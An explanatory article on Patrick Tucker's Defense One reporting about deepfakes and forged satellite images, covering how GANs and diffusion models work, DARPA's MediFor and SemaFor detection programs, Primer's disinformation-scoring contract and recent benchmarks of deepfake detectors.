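# Patrick Tucker's reporting on deepfakes, AI disinformation and detection research

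## Patrick Tucker, Defense One and the basic terms

Patrick Tucker is the science and technology editor of Defense One, a US news site on defense and national security. Since 2019 he has reported there on AI-made media as a security threat. His subjects have included forged satellite images, software for spotting disinformation, Chinese research into AI-written propaganda, and Russian use of US-built AI systems. Over roughly the same years, the Pentagon paid for two large research programs on detecting fakes, and the methods for making fakes changed almost completely.

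Before he covered defense, Tucker wrote about the future in general. He was deputy editor of *The Futurist* magazine for nine years and wrote *The Naked Future: What Happens in a World That Anticipates Your Every Move?* (2014), according to GovExec's *Author Archive*. While at the magazine, he also directed communications for the World Future Society, a nonprofit, according to GLOBSEC US Foundation's *Patrick Tucker*. In a GovExec biography that appears to date from 2014, his title is technology editor of Defense One. He had the same title in 2019, and it later expanded to include "science."

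Defense One began in 2013 and publishes news, commentary and podcasts. It also holds live events where its journalists interview officials. Its parent company is GovExec, formerly Government Executive Media Group. In March 2020, the private equity firm Growth Catalyst Partners and the media executive Peter Goldstone bought a controlling stake in the group from Atlantic Media, according to GovExec's *Growth Catalyst Partners Acquires Significant Stake in Government Executive Media Group* (2020). Growth Catalyst Partners' undated *Portfolio* page still lists the group as a current investment.

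GovExec says in *Award-Winning Journalists Tara Copp, Jacqueline Feldscher, Jen Hlad, and Caitlin Kenney* (2021) that 77 percent of the audience comes from the executive branch, Congress and the military. The paying customers, however, are companies. GovExec describes itself as a platform "for companies serving the public sector" and offers to help them win market share in government.

### The reports and their sources

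Tucker's main reports on AI-made media for Defense One are these, each with the kind of source behind it:

- *The Newest AI-Enabled Weapon* (March 31, 2019), on faked satellite images: officials speaking at a conference that Defense One hosted with its sister site Nextgov.
- *Can AI Detect Disinformation?* (October 2020), on software for the Air Force and US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees the special operations forces of all the services: a contract announcement by Primer, the company building the software, and interviews with people connected to it.
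- *How China could use generative AI to manipulate the globe on Taiwan* (September 2023), on AI that produces new text, images, audio or video: a paper from the think tank RAND and its researchers' briefing for reporters. Tucker wrote a second report that month about Taiwan's side.
- *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (August 21, 2026): a talk by SOCOM's commander at a special operations conference, plus several unnamed officials.
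- *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones, cyberattack bots* (September 11, 2026), which also covers fake news: warnings from AI companies, going by the summary line under the headline.

A reporter can quote an official accurately and the official can still be wrong. Claims about threats are hard to check because the people who know most about a foreign program are often the least free to show their evidence. An intelligence official may have seen classified proof, but a conference audience hears only the conclusion and the speaker's job title.

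Officials also compete for money. The official who warned of Chinese forgeries in 2019 told Tucker's conference audience that funding was the biggest obstacle to defending against them. An agency with a real problem would ask for money too, so this is only weak evidence against the warning. But it is a reason to look for support from outside the agency, which a second official on the same stage doesn't quite provide.

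A contract announcement is better evidence of what a customer ordered than of what the product can do. The senior military figure in the 2020 report was Raymond Thomas, a former SOCOM chief who was by then on Primer's advisory board. Defense One disclosed the connection. Tucker was somewhat cautious about the company's plans, adding "That's the ambition, anyway" after describing a future accuracy score for news items.

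RAND's paper is easier to check because other researchers can follow its argument. But it was partly a forecast, and Defense One noted that the researchers told reporters they had no specific information that Taiwan would be a major target. Unnamed officials, like those Tucker quoted in August 2026, can criticize their own government more freely than named ones, but outsiders cannot weigh their record or motives. AI companies can see how customers use their products, which almost nobody else can, but they also have a stake in looking vigilant and in whatever rules the government writes.

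Defense One has a stake in access to officials, who are its sources, its readers and the speakers at its events. The 2019 conference was called Genius Machines, and in 2023 the company chose Tucker to lead a quarterly event series of the same name on AI in military operations, according to GovExec's *Defense One Announces Promotions Across Editorial Team* (2023). Trade publications commonly work this way, and it helps them get on-the-record comments from officials whom a general newspaper might not reach. It also means that the outlet sometimes reports a guest's remarks at its own event as news.

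### Deepfake, disinformation, influence operation

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI to pass for a real one. The "deep" comes from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a video of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms appeared on the website of the news channel Ukraine 24. Zelenskyy's office disowned it at once. In *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) call it the first high-profile use of a deepfake during an armed conflict and a turning point. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* says the video was of extremely low quality and had little real effect on Ukrainians. These judgments are compatible, but the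 two accounts date the video differently, the first to March 2 and the second to March 16.

Disinformation is false or misleading material spread with the intent to deceive. It doesn't require AI. Byman and colleagues recount that during the Cold War the KGB, the Soviet security service, spread the story that the US government had invented the AIDS virus to kill nonwhite people, and that many believed it.

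Disinformation is defined by intent, which can't be read from an image's pixels. A genuine photograph with a false caption can be disinformation, but software that looks for altered images will not flag it. Researchers at Northwestern University made a deepfake that was not disinformation, because its purpose was to study the technology. It showed Abu Mohammad al-Adnani, a dead leader of the Islamic State, speaking words that Syria's president Bashar al-Assad had spoken in a real video.

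An influence operation is an organized effort, often by a state and often hidden, to change what a foreign or domestic public believes or does. *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a recent example. A deputy editor in chief at RT, a Kremlin-linked news outlet, organized a network of more than 1,000 fake American social media profiles, which Russia created with AI. The Federal Security Service, one of the KGB's successors, bought the infrastructure, including US-based domain names, in April 2022. The profiles then spread anti-Ukraine and pro-Russia narratives. If an operation like this works, it does so by making an opinion look common, so it does not depend on any single convincing fake.

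### How a generative adversarial network works

The technique in Tucker's 2019 report is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One makes fakes, and the other tries to tell them from real examples. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014).

Tucker explained the generating network as an ordinary image classifier in reverse. A classifier starts from clusters of pixels and concludes that the picture shows a cat. The generating network starts from the cat and works out which pixels would have to be there. In the standard design, the other network, called the discriminator, only estimates how likely an image is to be real. Tucker's explanation gets the direction right, but it can leave the impression that the discriminator's job is to recognize objects such as cats or bridges. Fooling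 the discriminator doesn't show that a generator can make some other program, such as one that counts bridges in satellite photos, report a bridge.

Training runs in a loop:

1. Draw a batch of real images, x, and a batch of random noise, z. Each z is a list of random numbers, perhaps a hundred of them.
2. Feed each z to the generator, G, which turns it into an image, G(z). At the start the result looks like static.
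3. Feed both batches to the discriminator, D. For each image it returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real.
4. Adjust D so that real images score higher and generated ones lower.
5. Hold D still and adjust G so that its images score higher. A calculation known as backpropagation traces D's score back through D to the pixels and from there into G, which gives the direction in which to nudge each of G's settings. G itself never receives a real image.
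6. Repeat with fresh batches, many thousands of times.

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest as one formula:

min over G, max over D of V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real images in the first term and over random noise in the second. Adjusting D pushes V up, and adjusting G pushes it down. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so V can approach 0 from below but never pass it. With natural logarithms, and with every image in a batch getting the same score for simplicity, the values come out as follows:

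| State of D | D(x), real images | D(G(z)), fakes | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always right | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Mostly right | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.45 |
| No better than a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.39 |
| Scores fakes as highly as real images | 0.80 | 0.80 | −1.83 |

When D is right, both terms are log 0.99, about −0.01 each, and V is close to its upper limit. When D can only guess, both terms are log 1/2, or −0.693, and V is −1.386, or −log 4. The bottom row is not stable, because D could raise V from −1.83 to −1.39 by outputting 1/2 for every input, and step 4 moves it in that direction. So −log 4 is the lowest V that G can reach against the best possible discriminator.

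The paper also gives the best possible D for any fixed G. If p(x) is how often an image appears among the real examples and q(x) is how often it appears among the fakes, the best score is p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). An image three times as common among the real examples as among the fakes should get 0.75. The score is 1/2 everywhere only if the fakes follow the same distribution as the real images, in which case no detector that uses only the image can do better than chance.

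That result assumes networks of unlimited capacity and ideal training. In practice, a discriminator stuck at 1/2 may just be weak, and a better detector may still find traces it missed. The process is also fragile. Early in training, D rejects the fakes so easily that the second term gives G almost nothing to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training G to raise log D(G(z)) instead. When D gives a fake a score of 0.01, this makes the training signal to G about a hundred times as strong. Even then, generators often collapse into producing only a few kinds of image.

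Byman and colleagues point out that a forger who obtains a new detector can use the same loop to defeat it, by putting it in the discriminator's place and retraining the generator until the fakes pass. They compare the result to the long contest between antivirus firms and malware writers.

Their brief also describes how one system used GANs to make deepfake videos. The Northwestern system, TREAD, needed a 15-to-20-minute video of a "trainer", the person whose words the target would appear to say, along with a good headshot and an audio recording of the target. Training took several hours and had to be done once for each pair of trainer and target. After that, the trainer could record anything, in any language, and the system would produce a video of the target saying it. The researchers built it from public, open-source code and estimated that the hardware for such a system might cost no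 more than $10,000.

As of 2026, other methods have largely replaced GANs for making images and video. The main one is the diffusion model, which Jonathan Ho and colleagues brought to high image quality in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Engineers add noise to real images and train a network to estimate that noise. To make a new image, a computer starts with pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove it in small steps, usually guided by a written request. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol reported better image quality than the best GANs. Training is also more stable because there is no opposing network to keep in balance. Many current systems use a close relative of diffusion called flow matching, and some build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. GAN-style training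 is now used mostly for supporting tasks, such as sharpening detail or reducing the number of steps. With a written request and a reference picture, a forger can now do much of what took TREAD a separate training run for each target.

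## Faked satellite images: the 2019 report and what followed

Todd Myers, the automation lead at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said at the Genius Machines conference in March 2019 that China was using GANs to alter pictures of the Earth. The NGA provides the US military with maps and analysis of satellite images. "The Chinese are well ahead of us. This is not classified info," Myers said, adding that they were already doing it "for nefarious reasons." Tucker published the remarks on March 31 and wrote that forged landscapes made worries about faked videos of celebrities and world leaders look "quaint."

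### The bridge that is not there

Myers's example was a forged bridge. Spelled out, the attack would go roughly like this:

1. The forger takes a real satellite image of a river and uses a GAN to add a bridge, with matching shadows and approach roads.
2. The forger gets the image into a collection that the other side uses.
3. The other side's image-recognition software labels the shape as a bridge, and an analyst who relies on the software passes the report on.
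4. Planners choose a route over the bridge, and troops train for it.
5. The troops reach the river and find no crossing. "Then there's a big surprise waiting for you," Myers said.

The second step is probably the hardest, because armed forces get much of their imagery directly from their own satellites or from commercial operators, and a picture posted online would not reach a planner by itself. Myers worried about the growing reliance on open sources, where a few expertly altered data sets could cause havoc, and asked the audience to imagine such fakes in Google Maps once self-driving trucks depended on it. A forger could also break in. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said of such intruders, "If you get to the data, you can get to the model."

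Myers's defense was to check every image against a second one of the same place from a different source. A forger who had altered one company's picture would then have to alter the other's as well. The two sources have to be independent, since two websites carrying the same file count as one. The images also have to be close in time, because an army could build or destroy a bridge between them. Myers called the defense slow and expensive because it means collecting and analyzing everything twice.

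In *Geo-DefakeHop* (2021), a paper from the University of Southern California and the Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Zhang and colleagues likewise judged that checking against other satellites would take analysts far too long. An NGA spokesperson quoted in Cosmos' *Hyped up hills in lying landscapes* seemed less concerned, pointing to historical records and a growing range of sources. Both can be right, because a planner can ask for a second look at the one bridge on a route even if nobody can check every bridge twice.

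Tucker also described a trick that a second image may not catch. Hava Siegelmann, a program manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's long-range research agency, had shown that small stickers on a stop sign can cause errors in image-recognition systems, though human drivers barely notice them. The photograph is genuine, so a second camera would record the same stickers. A human analyst or a different kind of sensor, such as radar, might still identify the object correctly.

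Tucker's broadest conclusion in the report was that the gap between the truth available to the government and the truth available to the public "may soon become unbridgeable," which would damage the credibility of the security agencies and the working of democratic institutions. The officials quoted in the report didn't go that far, although Andrew Hallman, who headed the CIA's digital directorate, spoke of "an existential battle for truth." The reasoning is that an intelligence agency can order another satellite pass to check an image, while a newspaper or human rights group often can't. A landscape also lacks the pulse and voice that can be checked in a faked person.

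### Was China ahead?

Tucker, citing Myers, called China "the acknowledged leader" in using GANs this way, but no one else in the report confirms it. Hallman and Shanahan talked about protecting data in general. Myers did not say who in China had made a forged image and gave no example, though someone could have shown one if the information really wasn't classified.

The report's only other evidence is that Chinese scholars used GANs in 2017 to identify roads, bridges and other features in satellite photos, which is image analysis rather than forgery. The skills carry over, because a network trained to turn photographs into maps can be retrained, with the inputs and outputs swapped, to turn maps into photographs. But in 2017 Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, also released CycleGAN, and one of their demonstrations turned street maps into aerial photographs.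 Open research therefore gives little reason to think China was well ahead, though secret programs would not appear in it.

Later writers repeated Myers's claim without adding evidence. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep fake geography*, cited Tucker's report as showing that forgers had altered satellite images for malicious purposes, and attributed the warning to the NGA. The University of Washington's press release about the study, *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021), credited a 2019 warning to the agency's director, apparently meaning Myers. Yet Zhao and colleagues could not find any GAN-made satellite images that were public or easy to get, so they had to make their own to study.

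The closest thing to later evidence is a case from February 2026, when MizarVision, a Chinese company, used AI to color a black-and-white image from the US satellite operator Vantor and posted the result. Vantor's Stephen Wood told SpaceNews, for *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, that this was the first time Wood had seen anyone digitally alter one of the company's images without permission. Coloring an image is a much smaller change than adding a bridge that doesn't exist. Wood's statement also implies that any Chinese forgeries since 2019 had not used Vantor's images in a way Wood had noticed. But a successful forgery might never be discovered, so this is weak evidence against Myers's claim, which is still unconfirmed.

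### Tacoma with the look of Beijing

The study by Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, and four colleagues was the first to publish a set of fake satellite images along with a way to detect them. They used CycleGAN, which trains two generators at once. One, G, turns a map tile x into a satellite-style image, and the other, F, turns a satellite image y back into a map. Each has its own discriminator, D. Training balances three terms:

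L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + β · L_cyc

L_cyc = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖

The first two terms are standard GAN adversarial losses. The third measures how much an image changes, pixel by pixel, after conversion from map to photo and back, or the reverse, and β sets its weight. If G moved a street, F could not restore the original map, and the third term would grow. Training therefore favors changes to an image's appearance that preserve its layout.

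The researchers trained the system on maps and satellite images of Seattle or Beijing, then gave it a map of Tacoma, Washington. The output kept Tacoma's street network and the positions of its buildings. The version based on Seattle showed low buildings and greenery, while the one based on Beijing showed buildings darkened by the shadows that taller ones would cast. According to the University of Washington release, a casual viewer might attribute the odd colors and shadows to poor image quality.

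The full set had 8,064 images, half real and half fake. The team measured 26 features of each image, covering color, brightness, edges, texture and repeating patterns, and trained a standard classifier on them. Real and fake images differed on 20 of the 26 features, according to Binghamton University's *Map integrity*. The fakes were dimmer and less colorful but had sharper edges, and their roofs were mottled, while real roofs were uniform. Co-author Chengbin Deng cautioned that these signs depended on the images used to make the fakes.

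Defense One's *A Better Way to Spot Deep-Faked Satellite Images* (2021) reported that the tool caught 94 percent of fakes, had an "overall reliability" of 73 percent, and wrongly flagged "several" real images. If reliability means the share of all images labeled correctly, and half of them were real, the tool must have called nearly half of the real ones fake, which is more than "several" suggests.

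Chen and colleagues reran the method and got a better balance. It caught 92 percent of the fakes, and 83 percent of the images it flagged were fake. It still raised a false alarm on nearly one real image in five. If an agency ran this tool on 10,000 images, 100 of them fake, it would catch about 92 of the fakes and raise about 1,900 false alarms.

This early result covered one generator and three cities. Within months, Chen and colleagues had a detector that scored 100 percent on the same images. It cuts each image into small blocks and examines the finest detail, which GANs reproduce badly. The smallest version does almost as well with about 800 adjustable numbers, very few for machine learning. Such a small program most likely succeeds because CycleGAN leaves obvious marks. Chen and colleagues called for a harder test with more cities and more generators.

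In *GDD* (2026), Arndt, Dias and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory assembled 18,410 real and fake overhead images. The fakes came from eight recent generators, only one of them a GAN. The team then trained five modern detectors on either the 2021 Washington images or its own images. The scores below are shares of correct answers, and guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | Trained and tested on 2021 images | Trained on 2021 images, tested on new set | Trained and tested on new set | Trained on new set, tested on unfamiliar generators |
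|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| AIDE | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Co-Spy | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| DINOv3-sup | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| SimLBR | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Detectors that were nearly perfect on the 2021 fakes did little better than guessing on newer ones, and two did worse. Training on the new set helped a great deal, but even the best detectors missed about a fifth of the fakes from unfamiliar generators. Co-Spy also misclassified as fake nearly half of the real images from sources absent from the training data. That is a serious defect for an agency that regularly takes in imagery from new satellites.

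The fake bridge Myers described would be even harder to detect, because most of the image around it would be real. Arndt and colleagues tested this kind of partial change separately by having software mark the altered pixels. The better of two tools scored 0.62 out of 1 as supplied and 0.80 after training on their images. Objects copied from one part of a picture to another were among the hardest changes to find, and a forger could add a bridge that way.

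### Fakes in wartime and in Google Earth

By 2026 forged satellite images were circulating in real conflicts, aimed at the public rather than at military planners. During the US-Israeli war with Iran, the *Tehran Times*, a state-aligned newspaper, posted "before" and "after" pictures of what it said was a destroyed American radar in Qatar. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026), a report for the news agency AFP, describes how researchers exposed the forgery. The "after" picture was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a different base, in Bahrain, taken the year before. A row of cars stood in the same positions in the original and the altered image. The fake still drew millions of views.

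Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR, in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, that real satellite images later showed damage to the Bahrain base, though not as the fake had shown it. No detector could have worked out from the fake image's pixels that the broader claim of damage was partly true.

Another fake image supposedly showed that US and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft in Iran. Its coordinates were gibberish, and AFP found that it contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google puts in images made with its AI. After a militant attack on the airport at Niamey, in Niger, Vantor used its own satellite imagery to disprove pictures of the civilian terminal on fire. Here a company provided Myers's second source for the public's benefit. Chopra also mentions reports of faked or AI-edited satellite images after the four-day war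 between India and Pakistan in 2025, and in the Russia-Ukraine war, but gives no details.

Automatic detectors played a smaller part. The German broadcaster DW ran one on a picture with added fire plumes, and it gave 73 percent confidence that AI had made the picture, but DW warned that such tools are known for false positives. A reverse image search was more useful because it pointed to a real satellite picture on which the fake was based. Some of the fakes may not have involved AI. Brady Africk, an open-source researcher, told AFP that people had made some by hand, pasting signs of damage onto real images.

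For public investigators, the bigger difficulty was getting real images to compare. Planet Labs, a large commercial satellite operator, held back its high-resolution pictures of the Middle East for two weeks, according to Hvylya's *Real satellite images vanish over the Middle East*, which cites *The Economist*. Matt Korda says in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) that Planet acted at the Trump administration's request. This is close to the gap Tucker had predicted, though a restriction on genuine pictures helped to create it.

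On July 30, 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth, the free service that many of these investigators use for checking. A user could zoom in on a place, click "create image" and type a description. Brumfiel reports that NPR easily made pictures of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's oil terminal, and of a flooded US Capitol. The tool blocked none of the requests from Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, which included a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza and a nuclear plant in Iran. Korda used it to add a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one.

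Google replied that every image carried the SynthID watermark. It also said that generated images did not appear in the main Google Earth view for other users, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). Neither measure helps much once someone posts a screenshot and others share it without checking. On July 31, a day after the launch, Google said that people had shared images that appeared to break its rules, and it withdrew the feature while it worked on stronger safeguards.

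Korda expected such pictures to harm analysts outside government, who depend on public platforms, and to damage trust in genuine images, but he did not expect them to fool another country's military intelligence. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that governments would now be more likely to dismiss real satellite pictures as fake.

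## Detecting fakes: two DARPA programs and a Special Operations contract

DARPA began paying for automatic detection of fakes in 2016, three years before Todd Myers warned about forged satellite images. Its first program was Media Forensics (MediFor), and Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) followed in 2020. According to DARPA's *MediFor*, people who manipulated digital images had the advantage at the outset. Almost anyone could get good editing software, while forensic tools covered only parts of the problem and could not handle large volumes. DARPA wanted one platform that would automatically detect changes to an image or video and explain how they were made.

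### Pixels, physics and meaning

GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI* reports that at a DARPA conference, Matt Turek, who managed MediFor, described three levels of checking.

Digital integrity concerns the pixels. For example, a camera sensor leaves a faint pattern of noise across every picture it takes, and a patch copied from another picture interrupts that pattern. Physical integrity concerns whether the scene obeys the laws of physics. Shadows should agree with the position of the light, and a moving boat should leave a realistic wake. Semantic integrity concerns what the picture supposedly shows, and checking it usually takes outside information.

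Turek gave the weather as an example of a semantic check. Researchers used pictures with accurate records of time and place, looked up the weather for each, and trained a network to estimate temperature and humidity from the pixels alone. If a caption dates a photograph to a freezing morning but the network estimates a warm, humid day, an analyst has a reason to doubt the caption, even if nobody has altered the image.

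Each MediFor detector gave a file a score, and "fusion" algorithms merged the scores into one so that analysts could start with the most doubtful files, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*. Fusion helps when detectors fail on different files, because a forger who hides the traces that one detector picks up may leave others. Turek compared the tools to spam filters and said that society would also need new policies and a more skeptical public.

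### How well MediFor's detectors worked

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the detectors every year from 2017 to 2020. The people who made the test files logged each edit, so the graders knew what had changed and where. Testing every sequence of four edits from a set of 70 kinds, at two strengths and with 125 examples of each, would have needed 70⁴ × 2 × 125 images, or about 6 billion. Fiscus, Guan and colleagues (2020) called that "laughably over execution budget" in *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview*. The final test had 20,000 images.

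NIST used two main measures. The first, AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The second is the share of fakes a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 5 percent of real files.

| 2020 test | AUC of a leading detector | Fakes caught at 5% false alarms |
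|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.81 | 44% |
| Video alone | 0.92 | 27% |
| Video with metadata | 0.99 | 94% |
| Does one image contain part of another? | 0.60 | 13% |

The row for video alone shows a detector that was good at ranking files but poor at the strict settings a busy agency would need. Both results are possible because the AUC is also the average share of fakes caught across all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100 percent. To reach 0.92, the detector must have caught about 96 percent of fakes on average at false-alarm rates above 5 percent.

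Metadata, the technical information stored with a file, made a huge difference to detection, but social networks often strip it out and forgers can alter it. The image detector with the highest AUC had scored above 0.99 on its developers' own images but did much worse on NIST's.

Detectors were much worse at locating changes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the best score was 0.25 for marking the altered part of an image and 0.003 for marking the altered stretch of a video. Among 24 kinds of image edit, areas filled in by a GAN were the hardest to locate.

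There was still progress. *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best AUC for video in the 2018 test was only 0.59, though NIST used different videos that year. Two other 2018 results bear on old photographs with false captions. The best system for judging whether a picture came from a claimed event scored 0.85. Another system, given a picture, searched about a million images and put 90 percent of the related ones in its top 300 results. All these figures are for single systems, and MediFor's fused score may have been higher.

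### What SemaFor added

According to ThinkND's *Ten Years Hence 2021*, MediFor relied heavily on what Turek called "statistical fingerprints," traces that a machine can find but the human eye can't. A forger with a little more data or computing power can often disguise them. Researchers at the security firm FireEye demonstrated this in 2020, according to Defense One's *Deepfakes Are Getting Better, Easier to Make, and Cheaper* (2020). Deepfakes made with unmodified public software were fairly easy to detect, but detection accuracy fell to about 78 percent when the software had been tuned on a custom set of images.

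SemaFor therefore looked for errors of meaning, such as a GAN-made face with mismatched earrings. DARPA's *SemaFor* explains that a forger has to get every detail right, so a defender needs to find only one mistake, or very few.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because every check also raises false alarms. Some people do wear mismatched earrings. If a defender runs 100 independent checks, and each wrongly flags about 1 percent of real pictures, then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, of real pictures will fail at least one. The defender therefore has to require several errors or an obvious one before calling a picture fake, which lets a forger get away with some small mistakes. The defender's advantage also lasts only as long as image generators keep making such mistakes.

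SemaFor also aimed at attribution, inferring whether a file came from a particular person or organization, and characterization, judging whether someone had made it for a malicious purpose. The latter comes close to the definition of disinformation. Both are harder to test than detection because a grader has to know who made a file and why. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* mentions trials in simulated information warfare but gives no scores.

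In March 2024, during SemaFor's last phase, DARPA opened a public catalog of the program's tools and announced a series of public contests called AI FORCE. By then the two programs had produced hundreds of tools and methods, according to DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024). Contestants had to separate fully AI-made images from authentic ones, a category that included photographs edited without AI. This task was much narrower than SemaFor's because contestants did not have to determine who made an image or why.

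SemaFor ended in September 2024. In March 2025, DARPA signed an agreement for the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, to run the contests and award research grants, according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025). Aptima, the company that had led SemaFor's testing, received a separate contract in 2025 to find markets for the tools and build working prototypes. Its testing work meant it knew the tools' weaknesses well, but it now also had a stake in finding buyers.

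### Blinking and pulse

The mistakes that reveal a fake face can disappear quickly. Early deepfake programs learned mostly from photographs of people with their eyes open, so the faces they produced didn't blink normally, and in 2018 researchers used this flaw to detect them. A forger could fix it by adding pictures of closed eyes to the training set.

Pulse seemed a more durable way to detect fakes. Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the skin, which shifts the skin's color too slightly for a person to notice but enough for software to measure in a good video. Tucker's 2019 report on satellite images mentioned that pulse could expose a fake face, and Defense One repeated in 2020 that it does not reproduce well in faked video, as many researchers then believed.

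In 2025, a team in Berlin showed that the assumption no longer held. The researchers filmed 12 people and recorded heart signals from some of them to confirm that their software measured pulse correctly. They then made deepfakes from the footage. The fakes had a realistic heart rate, carried over from the "driver," the person whose movements the fake face copied. The team found the same in an older public set of deepfakes, so the 2019 statement may have been too strong even when Tucker wrote it.

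Some earlier pulse detectors may not have measured pulse at all. One group found that its detector worked better on color changes at about 280 to 900 beats per minute, far above a normal heart rate, which suggests it was picking up some other trace of the forgery. Pulse may still help expose fakes, as preliminary work suggests that blood flow in a fake may have an implausible pattern across the face. The Berlin experiments also leave open whether pulse can expose video generated entirely from a text prompt, which has no driver to supply a heartbeat.

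### Primer: from files to claims

In October 2020 Tucker reported for Defense One on a different problem, judging whether a claim is true. Primer, whose software summarized large amounts of text, had won a contract from the Air Force and SOCOM to build a tool over the next year to find and assess suspected disinformation. Raymond Thomas, a former SOCOM chief on Primer's advisory board, told Tucker that after a successful raid "the bad guys would spin it so fast" that US forces faced claims of collateral damage.

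An altered picture may carry traces of the alteration. The sentence "the strike killed six civilians" reads the same whether it is true or false, so software has to rely on who said it and what others say. Primer's plan went roughly like this:

1. Collect news stories and social media posts about an event, such as a military strike.
2. Group them by who is claiming what.
3. Have Air Force and SOCOM users mark which sources they find credible.
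4. Train the network on those judgments.
5. Give each new claim a score based on its source and on what more credible sources say, and let the user see the reasons.

Only the first two steps worked when Tucker saw the software. Primer demonstrated it on the fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan, where it sorted the rival accounts and showed how they had changed over time. Tucker remarked that a reader could learn much the same from a newspaper story.

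The third step is the weakest. Soldiers judging a report about their own side's raid are not neutral, and a network trained on their judgments may learn to give low scores to anyone who contradicts them. Official accounts can be wrong. In August 2021 the US military defended a drone strike in Kabul, then admitted less than three weeks later that the strike had killed ten civilians. A system that scored claims by the standing of their source could have marked the early, correct reports of civilian deaths as doubtful.

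Primer also had a related $1 million Air Force contract to address disinformation about COVID-19, described in Nextgov's *Air Force Turns to Machine Learning to Fight COVID-19 Disinformation*. The contract covered detecting bots and machine-written text and analyzing claims, with delivery due in the second quarter of 2021. One of Primer's examples was a paper claiming similarities between the coronavirus and HIV. Its authors withdrew it within three days, yet it was still among the most tweeted papers more than nine months later. Software can handle such a case because it can look up the public record of the withdrawal, but few claims about an air strike have a comparable record.

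Neither the military nor Primer appears to have published test results from either contract, and it is unclear whether the accuracy score ever worked. Primer's chief executive, Sean Gourley, told Tucker that information attacks, like roadside bombs, are cheap to make and expensive to defend against. Gourley had a product to sell, but his view is still useful to weigh against DARPA's hope that defenders could gain the advantage.

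### Detectors on fakes in circulation

Laboratory scores are a poor guide to how a detector will perform on social media, where files arrive shrunk, compressed and edited by several people. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages, that users of social media and a free checking service had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The AUC of open-source detectors was about half what it had been on older test sets. The best commercial products correctly labeled 78 percent of videos, 82 percent of images and 89 percent of audio.

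The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. But people tended to submit files they could not judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder to classify than an ordinary feed. One easily exploited weakness was background music, which cut the accuracy of audio detectors by 18 percentage points, even after they had been trained on part of the new material.

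*Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that better training can bring simple open-source detectors close to the performance of commercial ones on the same images.

In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested detectors, including three developed under SemaFor, on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes. On images, the three had AUCs of 0.30, 0.43 and 0.57, so two did worse than chance. One classified 99 percent of the fake images as real. These are poor results for tools that DARPA said in March 2024 were ready for commercial use, but they do not show how well the whole program worked. The three were older detectors built for particular kinds of fake, nobody was updating them for new kinds, and Lin and colleagues did not test SemaFor's full collection working together.

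The best commercial tool labeled 93.5 percent of the images correctly. A program that called every image fake would have scored about 86 percent, because that share of the images was fake. On video, all three commercial tools did worse than a program that called everything fake. OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had the highest AUC of any system on both images (0.97) and video (0.85). Paid models of this kind can search the web, so some of that performance may come from finding published fact-checks.

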